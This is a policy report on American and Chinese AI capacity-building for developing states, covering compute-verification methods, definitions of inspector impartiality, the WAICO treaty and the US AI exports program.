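# American and Chinese offers of AI help to developing states, and whether they would bias checks on AI activity

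## What would a state have to check, and what would make its checks impartial?

The United States and China both offer developing states help with artificial intelligence, which diplomats call AI capacity-building. It includes equipment, models, money, training and advice on how to govern the technology. Much of it is business as well as aid, so the provider may be a government, a company, or a company backed by a government. No international agreement yet limits what states and companies may do with AI, but researchers have proposed some. Under one of them, a recipient state might have to inspect data centers on its own soil that one of the two powers built, equipped or uses. No state has ever carried out an inspection under an AI agreement, so evidence on whether the help would bias one has to come from chip export controls, foreign aid and older inspection regimes.

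An imaginary state has two large data centers, each with 5,000 AI chips. An American company equipped one and runs it from abroad. A Chinese company built the other and trained the local engineers who maintain it. The state has joined an agreement, also imaginary, that requires it to report each year how many chips each site holds, whether anyone has used them to train a very large model, and who the customers are. Its officials must get most of this information from the two companies.

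### Chips, models and customers

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, which companies house by the thousand in data centers that supply electricity, cooling and fast links between chips. To train a model, engineers feed it data and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the trained model for users is called inference. Inference can use the same chips, but it needs much less traffic between groups of chips.

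A data center's nationality is hard to determine. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, so an American-supplied site may well be running a Chinese model. Customers in one country can also rent chips in another over a network, so a single chip may have an American maker, a local owner and a Chinese user. Washington has begun to restrict such rentals by Chinese firms, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A state that recorded only who owns the building would miss which models run there and who uses the chips, the two things both powers most want to know.

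### What an agreement might ask for

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a strict agreement to prevent the premature development of artificial superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and some dangerous research, but leave current, safe applications alone. Because the parties do not trust each other, verification (checking whether they keep their promises) is a key part of the design.

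*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a scheme that starts with duties each government places on companies in its own territory. Companies would notify the government before a very large training run, describe their security, report large data centers and large computing jobs for foreign customers, and share the results of safety tests. Belfield defines "very large" by the usual threshold as of 2024, 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Governments would rather regulate what a model can do, but they often learn this only after training, so the threshold serves as a proxy for danger.

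The state with two data centers would mainly have to check chips, training runs and customers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret buildings, partly because covert data centers may be hard to detect and partly because few companies make the chips. They add that as distributed training improves, several modest data centers can do the work of a big one by training one model together. They conclude that inspectors may therefore have to watch even relatively small sites, and they give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium quantity.

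Suppose that training runs are limited to 10²⁶ operations, and that two sites each have 5,000 chips performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run that reached the limit would take about 69 million chip-hours. Each site has about 44 million chip-hours in a year, so an inspector who looked at only one would correctly conclude that it could not have broken the limit by itself that year. But the two sites together have 88 million chip-hours, enough for a shared run over the limit, which the inspector would miss.

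The threshold may not last, because Belfield's scheme assumes that progress will keep depending on more compute. Belfield concedes that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case for the scheme, and Scher and Thiergart count both among the core difficulties of verification. A future agreement might therefore set a lower threshold or also cover how people use finished models, and either change would give the host state more to check. The use of open-weight models is especially hard to monitor. Scher and Thiergart's most promising idea for monitoring use is to keep a model's parameters locked inside one closely watched data center, which cannot work for a model that anyone may already have downloaded.

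### What inspectors could use now

Some means of checking are much readier than others. The judgments in the table are based mainly on Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates, so they are least reliable for the newer hardware.

| Means | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations by operators | What each company admits to holding, running and renting out | Usable now, but worth little without a cross-check |
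| Site visits, chip counts, cameras | Whether the declared chips are there and stay there | Usable now, given physical access |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Undeclared activity of many kinds | Usable now, with strong precedent |
| Logs of what the chips did | Whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run | Partly usable; confirming the logs is difficult |
| Limits on data traffic between groups of chips | That the chips cannot usefully join a large training run | Probably within reach of existing technology |
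| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where a chip is | Needs chips that better resist tampering |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Whether a chip's work matches the declaration | Needs development and testing |

Logs can help inspectors check both training runs and customers. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a registry of everything its chips have done. Inspectors confirm as much of the registry as they can, then check whether a forbidden run would fit into the remaining hours. If they could account for 36 million of a site's 44 million chip-hours, 8 million would remain, far short of the 69 million in the example above. Inspectors can confirm declared jobs by rerunning a sample and comparing results, but an operator is unlikely to hand over valuable code unless the rerun takes place in a data center that all parties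 trust. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". Measuring power consumption is less intrusive, but it is unreliable when a well-funded state is trying to disguise the work.

Belfield mentions a lighter method, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. The findings from site visits would then have to match the usage reports.

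Other methods change the hardware. Engineers could join chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to anything outside it. Such a group could still be used to answer users' questions, but it could not exchange data fast enough to contribute efficiently to a big distributed training run. Scher and Thiergart like this option because inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see anyone's code. Location checks estimate a chip's position from the delays in signals it exchanges with servers in several places. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can fake the location.

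In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one type of secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Those two years have passed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 24, 2026) still describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity. It calls for more research and testing before the two countries can settle on practical arrangements.

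A state that took on such duties today would therefore work mainly with declarations, visits, interviews and whatever logs the operators chose to share. Scher and Thiergart are not very worried about this, because generous physical access can often make up for missing technology. But these methods also leave the most to the judgment of the officials who use them, who decide which site to visit, how long to stay, which gaps in a log to query and what to write down afterwards. That gives officials more room to favor a friend than a tamper-proof chip would.

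### The national authority and the inspectorate

A national authority and an international inspectorate would probably share the work. The authority, an office of the host state, would collect the declarations, visit the sites and deal with the outside world, and the inspectorate would check what the authority sent it. Belfield proposes a roughly similar arrangement, in which national regulators gather usage reports and audit data centers, while an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, harmonizes and monitors the national regimes. The agency would develop in five phases and start its own trial audits and inspections in the last, after it had run model evaluations and begun to monitor compliance with its rules.

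In an arrangement like this, the inspectorate depends heavily on the national authority, at least in the early years. If the authority counts chips carefully at one site and casually at the other, the inspectorate receives two reports that look alike. It can correct for the difference only where it has independent information, from its own visits or from chip makers' shipping records.

Belfield also proposes barring states without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. This would give a government good reason to set up a national authority, but also a reason to hope that the authority finds nothing, since a scandal at either data center could endanger the chip supply to both. That pressure could make the authority equally lenient with everyone, without favoring either provider.

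Most writing on AI verification has paid little attention to host states. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their work as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments could check on each other. They observe that verification is easier when compute sits in few countries, because fewer governments have to take part. AI capacity-building makes verification harder when it puts advanced chips in new countries, because the arrangement may then rely on the honesty and skill of each new host government.

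### Where the talks stand

No government has agreed to any of this. The AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing came out of the leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026. At first only the Chinese side announced it as a formal outcome, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. In September, after a second summit in Washington, the two sides agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and hold a round of the dialogue in November, according to the Chinese release in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The Associated Press saw no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though some analysts thought the working-level contacts were worthwhile (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

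In the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

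The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi Jinping called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, EconoTimes noted in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two sides had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Neither government has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*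 (2026).

The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Nothing they have announced so far requires either country, or any third country that hosts a data center, to admit inspectors. An incident channel depends on each side choosing to warn the other, and it does not let anyone count chips.

### What "impartial" means here

An authority is impartial, in the sense that matters for such an agreement, if it is equally likely to find and report like violations whoever the operator is. For any given kind of violation:

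P(find and report | American-supplied site) = P(find and report | Chinese-supplied site)

To expose a hidden training run, inspectors have to examine the right records and recognize the evidence, and their superiors have to pass the finding on to the inspectorate. Suppose that in a given year inspectors have a 50% chance of examining the relevant records at each of two sites, and an 80% chance of spotting a hidden training run when they do. If their superiors pass on every finding, the chance that a run is found and reported is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1, or 0.4, at both sites. If a minister quietly holds back half of the findings about one site, the chance for that site falls to 0.2, even though the inspectors have treated both sites alike. A review that looked only at the inspectors' conduct on site would miss this bias.

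The word "like" matters because 50 undeclared chips are a different matter from 3,000, and an authority may reasonably spend more time at a site with a bad record. But a bad record may itself result from uneven checking. Inspectors who always visit the same site will find most of their violations there, and can then cite those violations as grounds for going back. Impartiality also requires that false alarms be equally likely at both sites. An authority that catches every real violation at both, but regularly accuses the Chinese operator of things it has not done, is not impartial.

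Independence differs from impartiality, though people often use the words interchangeably. Independence depends on who pays the authority, who appoints its staff, and who owns the equipment it uses. Such ties are a good reason to suspect bias, and they are easier to observe than bias, but they don't prove it. An official whose salary depends on a Chinese grant may still report a Chinese violation, and an official with no ties to anyone may be biased against Americans. Competence affects the chance of finding a violation, but an authority that is equally bad at finding violations everywhere is still impartial. Political neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for impartiality. A state can vote with Washington at the United Nations, host an American base, and still count American chips honestly, while a state that belongs to neither camp can shield whichever provider has a contract up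 for renewal.

Nobody will be able to directly measure the probabilities in this definition. Violations may be rare, there are few sites, and violations that the authority misses never enter the statistics. Even if there were exactly one violation at each of two sites, and the authority had an 80 percent chance of reporting one and a 40 percent chance of reporting the other, it would report both or neither 44 percent of the time. Outsiders will have to judge impartiality from things they can count, such as visits, hours on site, requests for logs and the time between a finding and a report. These are proxies, and a clever authority could keep them equal across sites while being more lenient toward a site it favored.

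An authority that inspects nobody would pass this test, because its chance of finding a violation is zero at both sites. That result seems right, since the authority is useless rather than biased. An agreement would need a minimum standard of detection as well as equal treatment, and a state could meet either one while failing the other. The definition is limited, though, because it takes no account of motive. A government might call off all inspections because it knows that inspectors would find a violation at one of the two sites. The chances of detection would still be equal, but only that site's provider would benefit.

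An authority that can read only one provider's logs is not impartial under the definition, even if its officials favor nobody. If the officials have learned to use the format of the American company's records, but none of them understands the system that produces the Chinese company's records, they would probably find a hidden training run at the American-supplied site and miss the same run at the Chinese-supplied site. (It could as easily be the other way round.) Calling such an authority partial may seem unfair to honest officials doing their best, so a separate term for the cause is useful. A capability gap is unequal checking that comes from what an authority is able to see, not from whom it prefers.

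The distinction matters for the remedy, since officials who play favorites need to be replaced or protected from pressure, while officials with a capability gap need training, readable records or outside experts. The distinction matters much less to a government that relies on the reports. In the earlier example, 8 million unexplained chip-hours at the American-supplied site and all 44 million at the Chinese-supplied one add up to 52 million a year, enough for a forbidden run in about sixteen months. The capability gap also puts the company that made its records readable at a disadvantage, because officials can detect only that company's violations. The help itself may cause the gap, if one provider has trained the officials on its own systems and the other has not.

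## What does China offer developing states?

The Chinese government offers developing states short courses, cooperation centers and membership of a new organization in Shanghai. Chinese companies sell equipment and release many of their models for anyone to download. The courses could reach officials who would one day staff a national authority and have to check the data centers where the Chinese equipment is installed.

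### Initiatives at the United Nations

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, traces the effort to October 2023, when Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative. In *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2025) says the initiative's message is that all countries should discuss and promote AI governance and share the benefits of AI. The initiative is a non-binding statement of Chinese policy.

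In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity-building proposed by China and a core group of other states. It passed by consensus, as no government insisted on a vote. Such resolutions are recommendations, so rich countries are not obliged to help. Basu (2026) points out in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, that the resolution links AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty.

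China followed the resolution with its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. The plan is China's own, so it cannot commit any other state. China and Zambia also founded the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which they chair together. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal club of states with an interest in common, and membership carries no legal duties. Basu counts eighty countries and UN entities in this one. (Basu also says that the Group tabled the 2024 resolution, but in Fu's account it came later.)

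The Group mainly holds meetings. In April 2025 its chairs sent UN members and international organizations a questionnaire about what they expected of the Group. By May 2026 it had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, according to Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*. Fu told that month's meeting that the Group and the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs would soon hold a workshop in Zhejiang province for countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific. Fu also called for more cooperation on computing power, but did not offer a specific amount.

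A government-hosted conference in Shanghai issued a second Chinese plan in July 2025, between those two meetings. The text, published by Xinhua as *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as a potential "international public good". Its thirteen points cover safety, data standards and infrastructure, including data centers, and it treats the UN as the main channel for governing AI, Basu notes. Like the earlier documents, it is a political program and creates no legal obligations.

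### A new organization in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the first of these projects to be based on a treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the same Shanghai conference, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). A year later, on July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

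Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November, China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

Signing a treaty usually signals that a government intends to join, and ratification binds the government to it. China's legislature voted to ratify the WAICO treaty on November 6, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that work to get the organization running would continue, according to the Chinese-language news report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). WAICO is therefore still being set up, although it already has a seat, a list of members and much publicity.

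The agreement defines WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and fair way. It is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which cites the Chinese news outlet Caixin. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

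The fullest official description of WAICO's work comes from Chinese state television, as relayed in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) by the Shanghai business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai). WAICO would first help build countries' AI capacity through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. Second, it would match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encourage joint open-source projects. Third, it would support the UN's role in AI governance. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body that coordinates communications among post-Soviet states, also lists harmonizing technical standards and making different countries' systems work together.

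None of these descriptions mentions inspecting or monitoring members. State television said that membership would not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others, which suggests that members would not be inspected. The word "unnecessary" could still allow some constraints, and the treaty itself may be worded differently. But a government that joined on those terms would have reason to object if WAICO's staff later asked to count its chips.

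The agreement has provisions on the organization's structure, decision-making and membership, according to Yicai, but the official summaries do not describe them in detail. The summaries also omit who will pay for WAICO and how many ratifications will bring the agreement into force. Funding matters because a body that depended on its host for most of its budget would lack the independence an inspectorate needs. Even without the power to inspect, WAICO could influence verification through its work on standards. If members adopted a common format for data center records, their officials would find records in that format easier to check than others. Whether this narrowed or widened a capability gap would depend on whether American companies used the format too.

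### Promises and delivery

Xi made three new promises in a speech the day after the signing. China would give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programs over five years (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, the published text of the speech). It would develop AI application centers with six groups of countries: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, and the main regional bodies of Southeast Asia (ASEAN) and of Latin America and the Caribbean (CELAC). It would also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather.

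The training promise amounts to 1,000 places a year. Spread evenly over about 130 developing countries, that would give each nearly 40 places in five years, which could make a difference to a national authority with a few dozen employees. But Xi did not say who would get the places, and they could go to engineers, teachers or diplomats as easily as to regulators. A place could also mean a two-day seminar or a three-month course.

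China's record so far is much smaller. In May 2025 Fu counted more than 180 participants from over 40 countries at two seminars, in Beijing and Shanghai. A year later Fu counted nearly 200 representatives at the Group of Friends' three workshops. If those three included the two earlier seminars, the third drew fewer than 20 people. More likely, the figures cover different events or count people differently. Even if the two figures do not overlap at all, the total is under 400 people in roughly two years, so the new promise requires at least five times the earlier pace. (Fu's figures cover only events linked to the UN resolution and the Group, and Chinese ministries and companies may have trained many others.)

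Some of the regional centers already existed. A China-BRICS AI development and cooperation center opened in Shanghai in January 2025, and Basu also mentions a China-Laos center. Both are meant to help build AI infrastructure and train people. China could therefore count existing centers toward the six it promised, depending on what "develop" means. A fair test of whether China delivers would look at each center's budget, staff and projects rather than whether it has officially opened.

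MAZU has little to do with the large training runs that an AI agreement might restrict. It could save lives in countries exposed to floods and storms, and it would give their weather services a lasting reason to work with Chinese suppliers. Xi's promises run until 2031, so it is too early to judge whether he has kept them.

### What Chinese companies supply

Xi's three promises include no chips or data centers. Companies supply those, often as part of larger digital projects. Under the Digital Silk Road, China's program of digital projects abroad, Chinese firms have exported 5G networks and facial recognition systems to Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. Basu says that Huawei and other Chinese companies now hold critical positions in the AI "stacks" of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. A stack is everything an AI service needs, from chips and networks up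 to models and applications.

Price is a large part of the appeal. Basu, who is generally critical of Beijing, says Chinese products are often cheaper and more efficient to deploy than Western ones. Governments may also get money for AI projects through groups where China has a leading role. A Shanghai Cooperation Organization text, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, encourages AI investment through the group's network of banks and voluntary support for members' projects, but sets no amounts.

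A health ministry that wanted a chatbot for rural clinics could get one from China in at least three ways. It could download an open-weight model and run it on its existing servers, in which case the developer would not see the clinics' questions or control how the ministry used the model. It could rent the service from a Chinese cloud company, which would keep the usage records, perhaps in another country. Or it could buy Huawei servers and keep the records itself, though it might need Huawei's engineers to maintain the machines and interpret the records. All three would count as Chinese AI help, but a national authority would have to ask a different party for evidence of AI activity in each case.

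Huawei also designs its own AI chips, sold under the name Ascend. This complicates checking a national authority's chip counts against manufacturers' shipping records. For most advanced chips, those records belong to American companies, but the inspectorate would have to get the Ascend records from Huawei. An agreement that obliged only American manufacturers to share their records would make undeclared American chips easier to find than undeclared Chinese ones.

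Chinese officials strongly encourage open-source AI. Xi did so in the July speech and Fu at the Group of Friends, and supporting open-source projects is one of WAICO's functions. But these policy statements do not oblige any Chinese company to keep publishing its models. Beijing could also restrict exports. Since 2020 it has required licenses to export certain AI technologies, including software that recommends content by analyzing personal data. A recipient state can keep using a model it has already downloaded but has no guarantee of getting the next version.

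### Sovereignty and security

Fu describes the seminars as a chance to share good practice, discuss global governance and see China's AI industry first-hand. Those descriptions lack the detail of a syllabus, so the best guide to what Chinese training covers on governance is the texts that China promotes alongside it.

China's offers repeatedly stress sovereignty. WAICO's members are to cooperate on the basis of sovereign equality and mutual respect, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's text calls for respecting national sovereignty while coordinating rules and technical standards. In practice, this means that each government decides how to regulate AI at home and that common rules need its consent. Many governments with no particular sympathy for China would agree with this principle, including some that have had outside lenders rewrite their budgets.

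Security has two meanings in Xi's speech, one of which is control over the technology. Xi wants countries to have laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and to keep AI under human control at all times. Officials trained this way might be well prepared to run a national authority, since they would be used to thinking that the state should know what large AI systems are doing.

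The other meaning concerns relations between states. Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He named no one, but the obvious target is American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization's text has a milder version, that international AI rules should balance development and security.

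These ideas could affect verification. An official who puts sovereignty first might resist foreign inspectors at every site, regardless of who supplied it. That would make violations harder to find, but it would not favor either provider. The warning about national security could favor Chinese companies. Suppose an agreement required host states to report Chinese companies that rented restricted American chips. An official who had learned to see such restrictions as an abuse might be slow to report a Chinese customer, yet quick to report an American one that broke some other rule. But a few days in a seminar may do little to change an official's views, and there is no public evidence yet that Chinese training has changed how any regulator treats a company.

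### Two accounts of China's aims

China presents its offer as a remedy for exclusion. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily* (经济日报), says that AI is advancing quickly while its governance lags, remains fragmented and badly underrepresents developing countries. Xi described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. Others share at least part of this view. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

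Critics doubt that China mainly wants to give other countries a say. Basu argues that Beijing wants global rules to reflect its preference for state control, and expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Chinese officials reply that WAICO will support the UN and leave its members free to work with anyone. Both accounts could be true, since a government can support the UN and also try to get its way there. Basu concedes that the United States shaped internet governance to suit its own values and companies. WAICO's 38 signatories make up about a fifth of the UN's membership, so if they acted together they would matter in a negotiation over who may inspect what. They are unlikely to act together, because the foreign policies of Brazil, Iran, Indonesia and Georgia have little in common.

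Critics also worry about the technology itself. Basu says that Huawei's position in foreign networks gives Beijing leverage, and cites allegations that Chinese equipment contains backdoors, which are hidden means of access that would allow spying. Huawei has long denied this, and Basu's essay documents no particular case. Even the possibility of a backdoor would be a problem for a national authority, because its plans for a surprise visit might travel over equipment made by the company it meant to visit. An authority that used American equipment would need to consider the same risk from its American supplier.

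Basu also warns that a Chinese language model might censor topics such as the right to protest wherever it runs. This objection is stronger for a model rented from a Chinese cloud company than for an open-weight model, which local engineers can retrain to answer differently if they have the skill and computing power. Such censorship would harm users, but it would have little effect on whether inspectors could count the chips in a data center.

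Basu is skeptical that China will win developing countries over to its view of governance. He or she attributes the spread of internet censorship mainly to domestic politics rather than imitation of China, and thinks a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy makes it unlikely that these countries will align with China wholesale. Basu also noted in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing was proposing. Within two months, the first of them signed the WAICO agreement. But their signatures are weak evidence that they agree with China's views, because the organization promised training and technology and asked for very little in return.

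## What does the United States offer developing states?

The American offer is mainly a sales program. Companies put together packages of chips, models and software, and the US government helps them find foreign buyers, obtain export licenses and apply for loans. Training is optional in the American program, whereas China has promised developing countries thousands of training places.

### From aid to exports

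In 2024 the American approach looked more like the Chinese one. In March the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution sponsored by the United States, *Seizing the Opportunities of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems for Sustainable Development*, just over three months before it adopted China's resolution on capacity-building. The American resolution was non-binding and passed by consensus, and it too called for helping developing countries share in the technology. Kenya's president, William Ruto, then made a state visit to Washington that had technology cooperation at its core, according to *A New Chapter in U.S.-Kenya Relations Links Silicon Valley and Silicon Savannah* (Munga, 2024). In September the State Department launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with American technology companies.

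In 2025 the Trump administration rapidly dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had run much of American foreign aid. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the new policy toward Africa as a pivot from aid to trade. The UN resolution still stands, but the documents that set up the export program mention neither it nor the partnership.

Trump started the AI export program on July 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14320. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), mainly aims to have American AI technologies, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. It does not mention developing countries as a group, though they may still benefit as customers.

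### What a package contains

The order directed the Commerce Department to invite companies to form consortia, each able to supply all five layers of what the order calls a full-stack package. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the department's detailed rules, many of which exclude suppliers from a "country of concern", a category in US defense law that includes China.

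| Layer | Examples | Main rule on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networks | Normally at least 51% US content by value |
| Data | Systems that prepare and label data | None from a country of concern |
| Models | Language models and other AI systems | Normally at least 51% US-owned; no open-weight models from a country of concern |
| Security | Protection of models and systems | None from a country of concern |
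| Applications | Tools for health, farming, schools or government | None from a country of concern |

Some of these rules are flexible. The department may accept a package with less than 51 percent American hardware, or reject one with more. A package may include a French open-weight model if an American company installs and supports it. In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply most of the hardware, but only in its home country. A Brazilian cloud company, for example, could do so for a package sold in Brazil but not in Chile.

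The ban on Chinese partners is firmer. No consortium member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in China or majority-owned by Chinese interests, and this covers the local firms that install and maintain the equipment. The hardware may still contain Chinese parts if the consortium discloses them. In the imaginary state with two data centers, a Chinese-owned maintenance firm could not work on the American package. A locally owned firm could serve both sites, but each might end up with its own engineers, trained on its own equipment. A national authority would then find few outside experts who understood both, and a capability gap could open.

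A package may also put no chips in the buyer's country. Salesforce, a business software company, leads one of the chosen consortia. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), the company offers AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, which run on American cloud infrastructure. If the health ministry that wanted a chatbot for rural clinics bought this service and the servers were abroad, the national authority would have no chips to count and would have to ask Salesforce for the usage records.

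### From 78 applications to 33 packages

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the program. A week after the deadline, the department was still asking the public how to design it, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The department opened the call for proposals on April 1, 2026 and closed it on June 30, after receiving 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026).

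On November 16 the department named 33 consortia, which make up 42 percent of the applications. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, and several lead more than one, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Stan describes the 33 as the first group, and the call sets no upper limit, so more may follow.

Between July and November the department also renamed the program the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which the department now uses in place of "AI". The National AI Center, which took in the applications, is now the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). Its web page describes it as the "primary national gateway" for such exports.

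The department applies the new name to AI regardless of its ability, so a Salesforce customer-service agent counts as American SI. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, which the strict agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent. Negotiators who wanted to restrict superintelligence would have to define it carefully, or they might appear to be banning software that American diplomats are trying to sell.

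### What selection brings

Selected packages go on a "menu" that US officials show to foreign governments and companies. The consortia behind them can also get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licenses and referrals to federal lenders. The International Trade Administration guarantees none of these, and a selected consortium still has to find a buyer.

Suppose a consortium wants to sell 5,000 advanced chips to an Indonesian company. Since November 19, the seller has needed a license under a rule that also covers Brazil and three other countries (the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). Officials may review the application sooner if the consortium has been selected, but they can still refuse the license or restrict who may use the chips.

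The financial help is largely credit and insurance. The executive order lists loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* says the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and the Trade and Development Agency would provide most of this. With a loan guarantee, the US government promises to repay the lender if the borrower does not, so the borrower usually pays less interest. Political risk insurance can compensate an investor if, for example, the host government seizes a data center. A government that has insured a site has a financial interest in how the host state, including its inspectors, treats that site.

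The available American funding is large for a development program but small for the AI industry. The Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation have about $305 billion in authorized funding for the next six years, according to IFP, an American think tank that advised the Commerce Department on the program's design. That is about $51 billion a year, which must also cover energy, transport and everything else the two agencies finance. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026, almost thirteen times that annual amount. Federal money might be enough to get a doubtful project in a poor country built, but it cannot pay for data centers everywhere.

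A second route was due to open on November 30 for companies with a particular deal in mind. They can apply to supply only the layers the buyer needs, rather than a full stack. This could suit a ministry that already has servers and wants an application to run on them.

### Training and advice on governance

The call for proposals lists "workforce-training or capacity-building components" as optional, along with letters of intent from buyers. A consortium can therefore be included on the menu without offering any training. Many will probably offer some, because a hospital that buys an AI system needs staff who can use it. But teaching nurses to question a chatbot does not prepare them to check a data center's logs.

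IFP came closer to what a national authority would need when it urged the Commerce Department to favor packages with a "sovereign evaluations toolkit", hardware and software that would let a government test American models for itself. Officials could use it to find out whether a model gives dangerous help with weapons, how easily users can get around its safeguards, and whether it complies with local law. The toolkit would follow standards from the US government's testing center. The April call does not require packages to include one.

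This toolkit would give an authority useful skills, though perhaps lopsided ones. IFP's stated purpose is to build trust in American models over competitors' models. If the toolkit handled only American models, officials would learn to find faults in those but not in Chinese ones. A better version would run the same tests on any open-weight model, including Chinese models that officials had downloaded.

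IFP also recommends confidential computing, a hardware feature that protects data while a chip is processing it. This would reassure a government that did not want an American company reading its citizens' medical records, but a customer could use the same protection to hide a forbidden training run from an inspector. IFP expects the American operator to keep monitoring overall capacity, so the inspector might still learn how many chips a customer had used and for how long.

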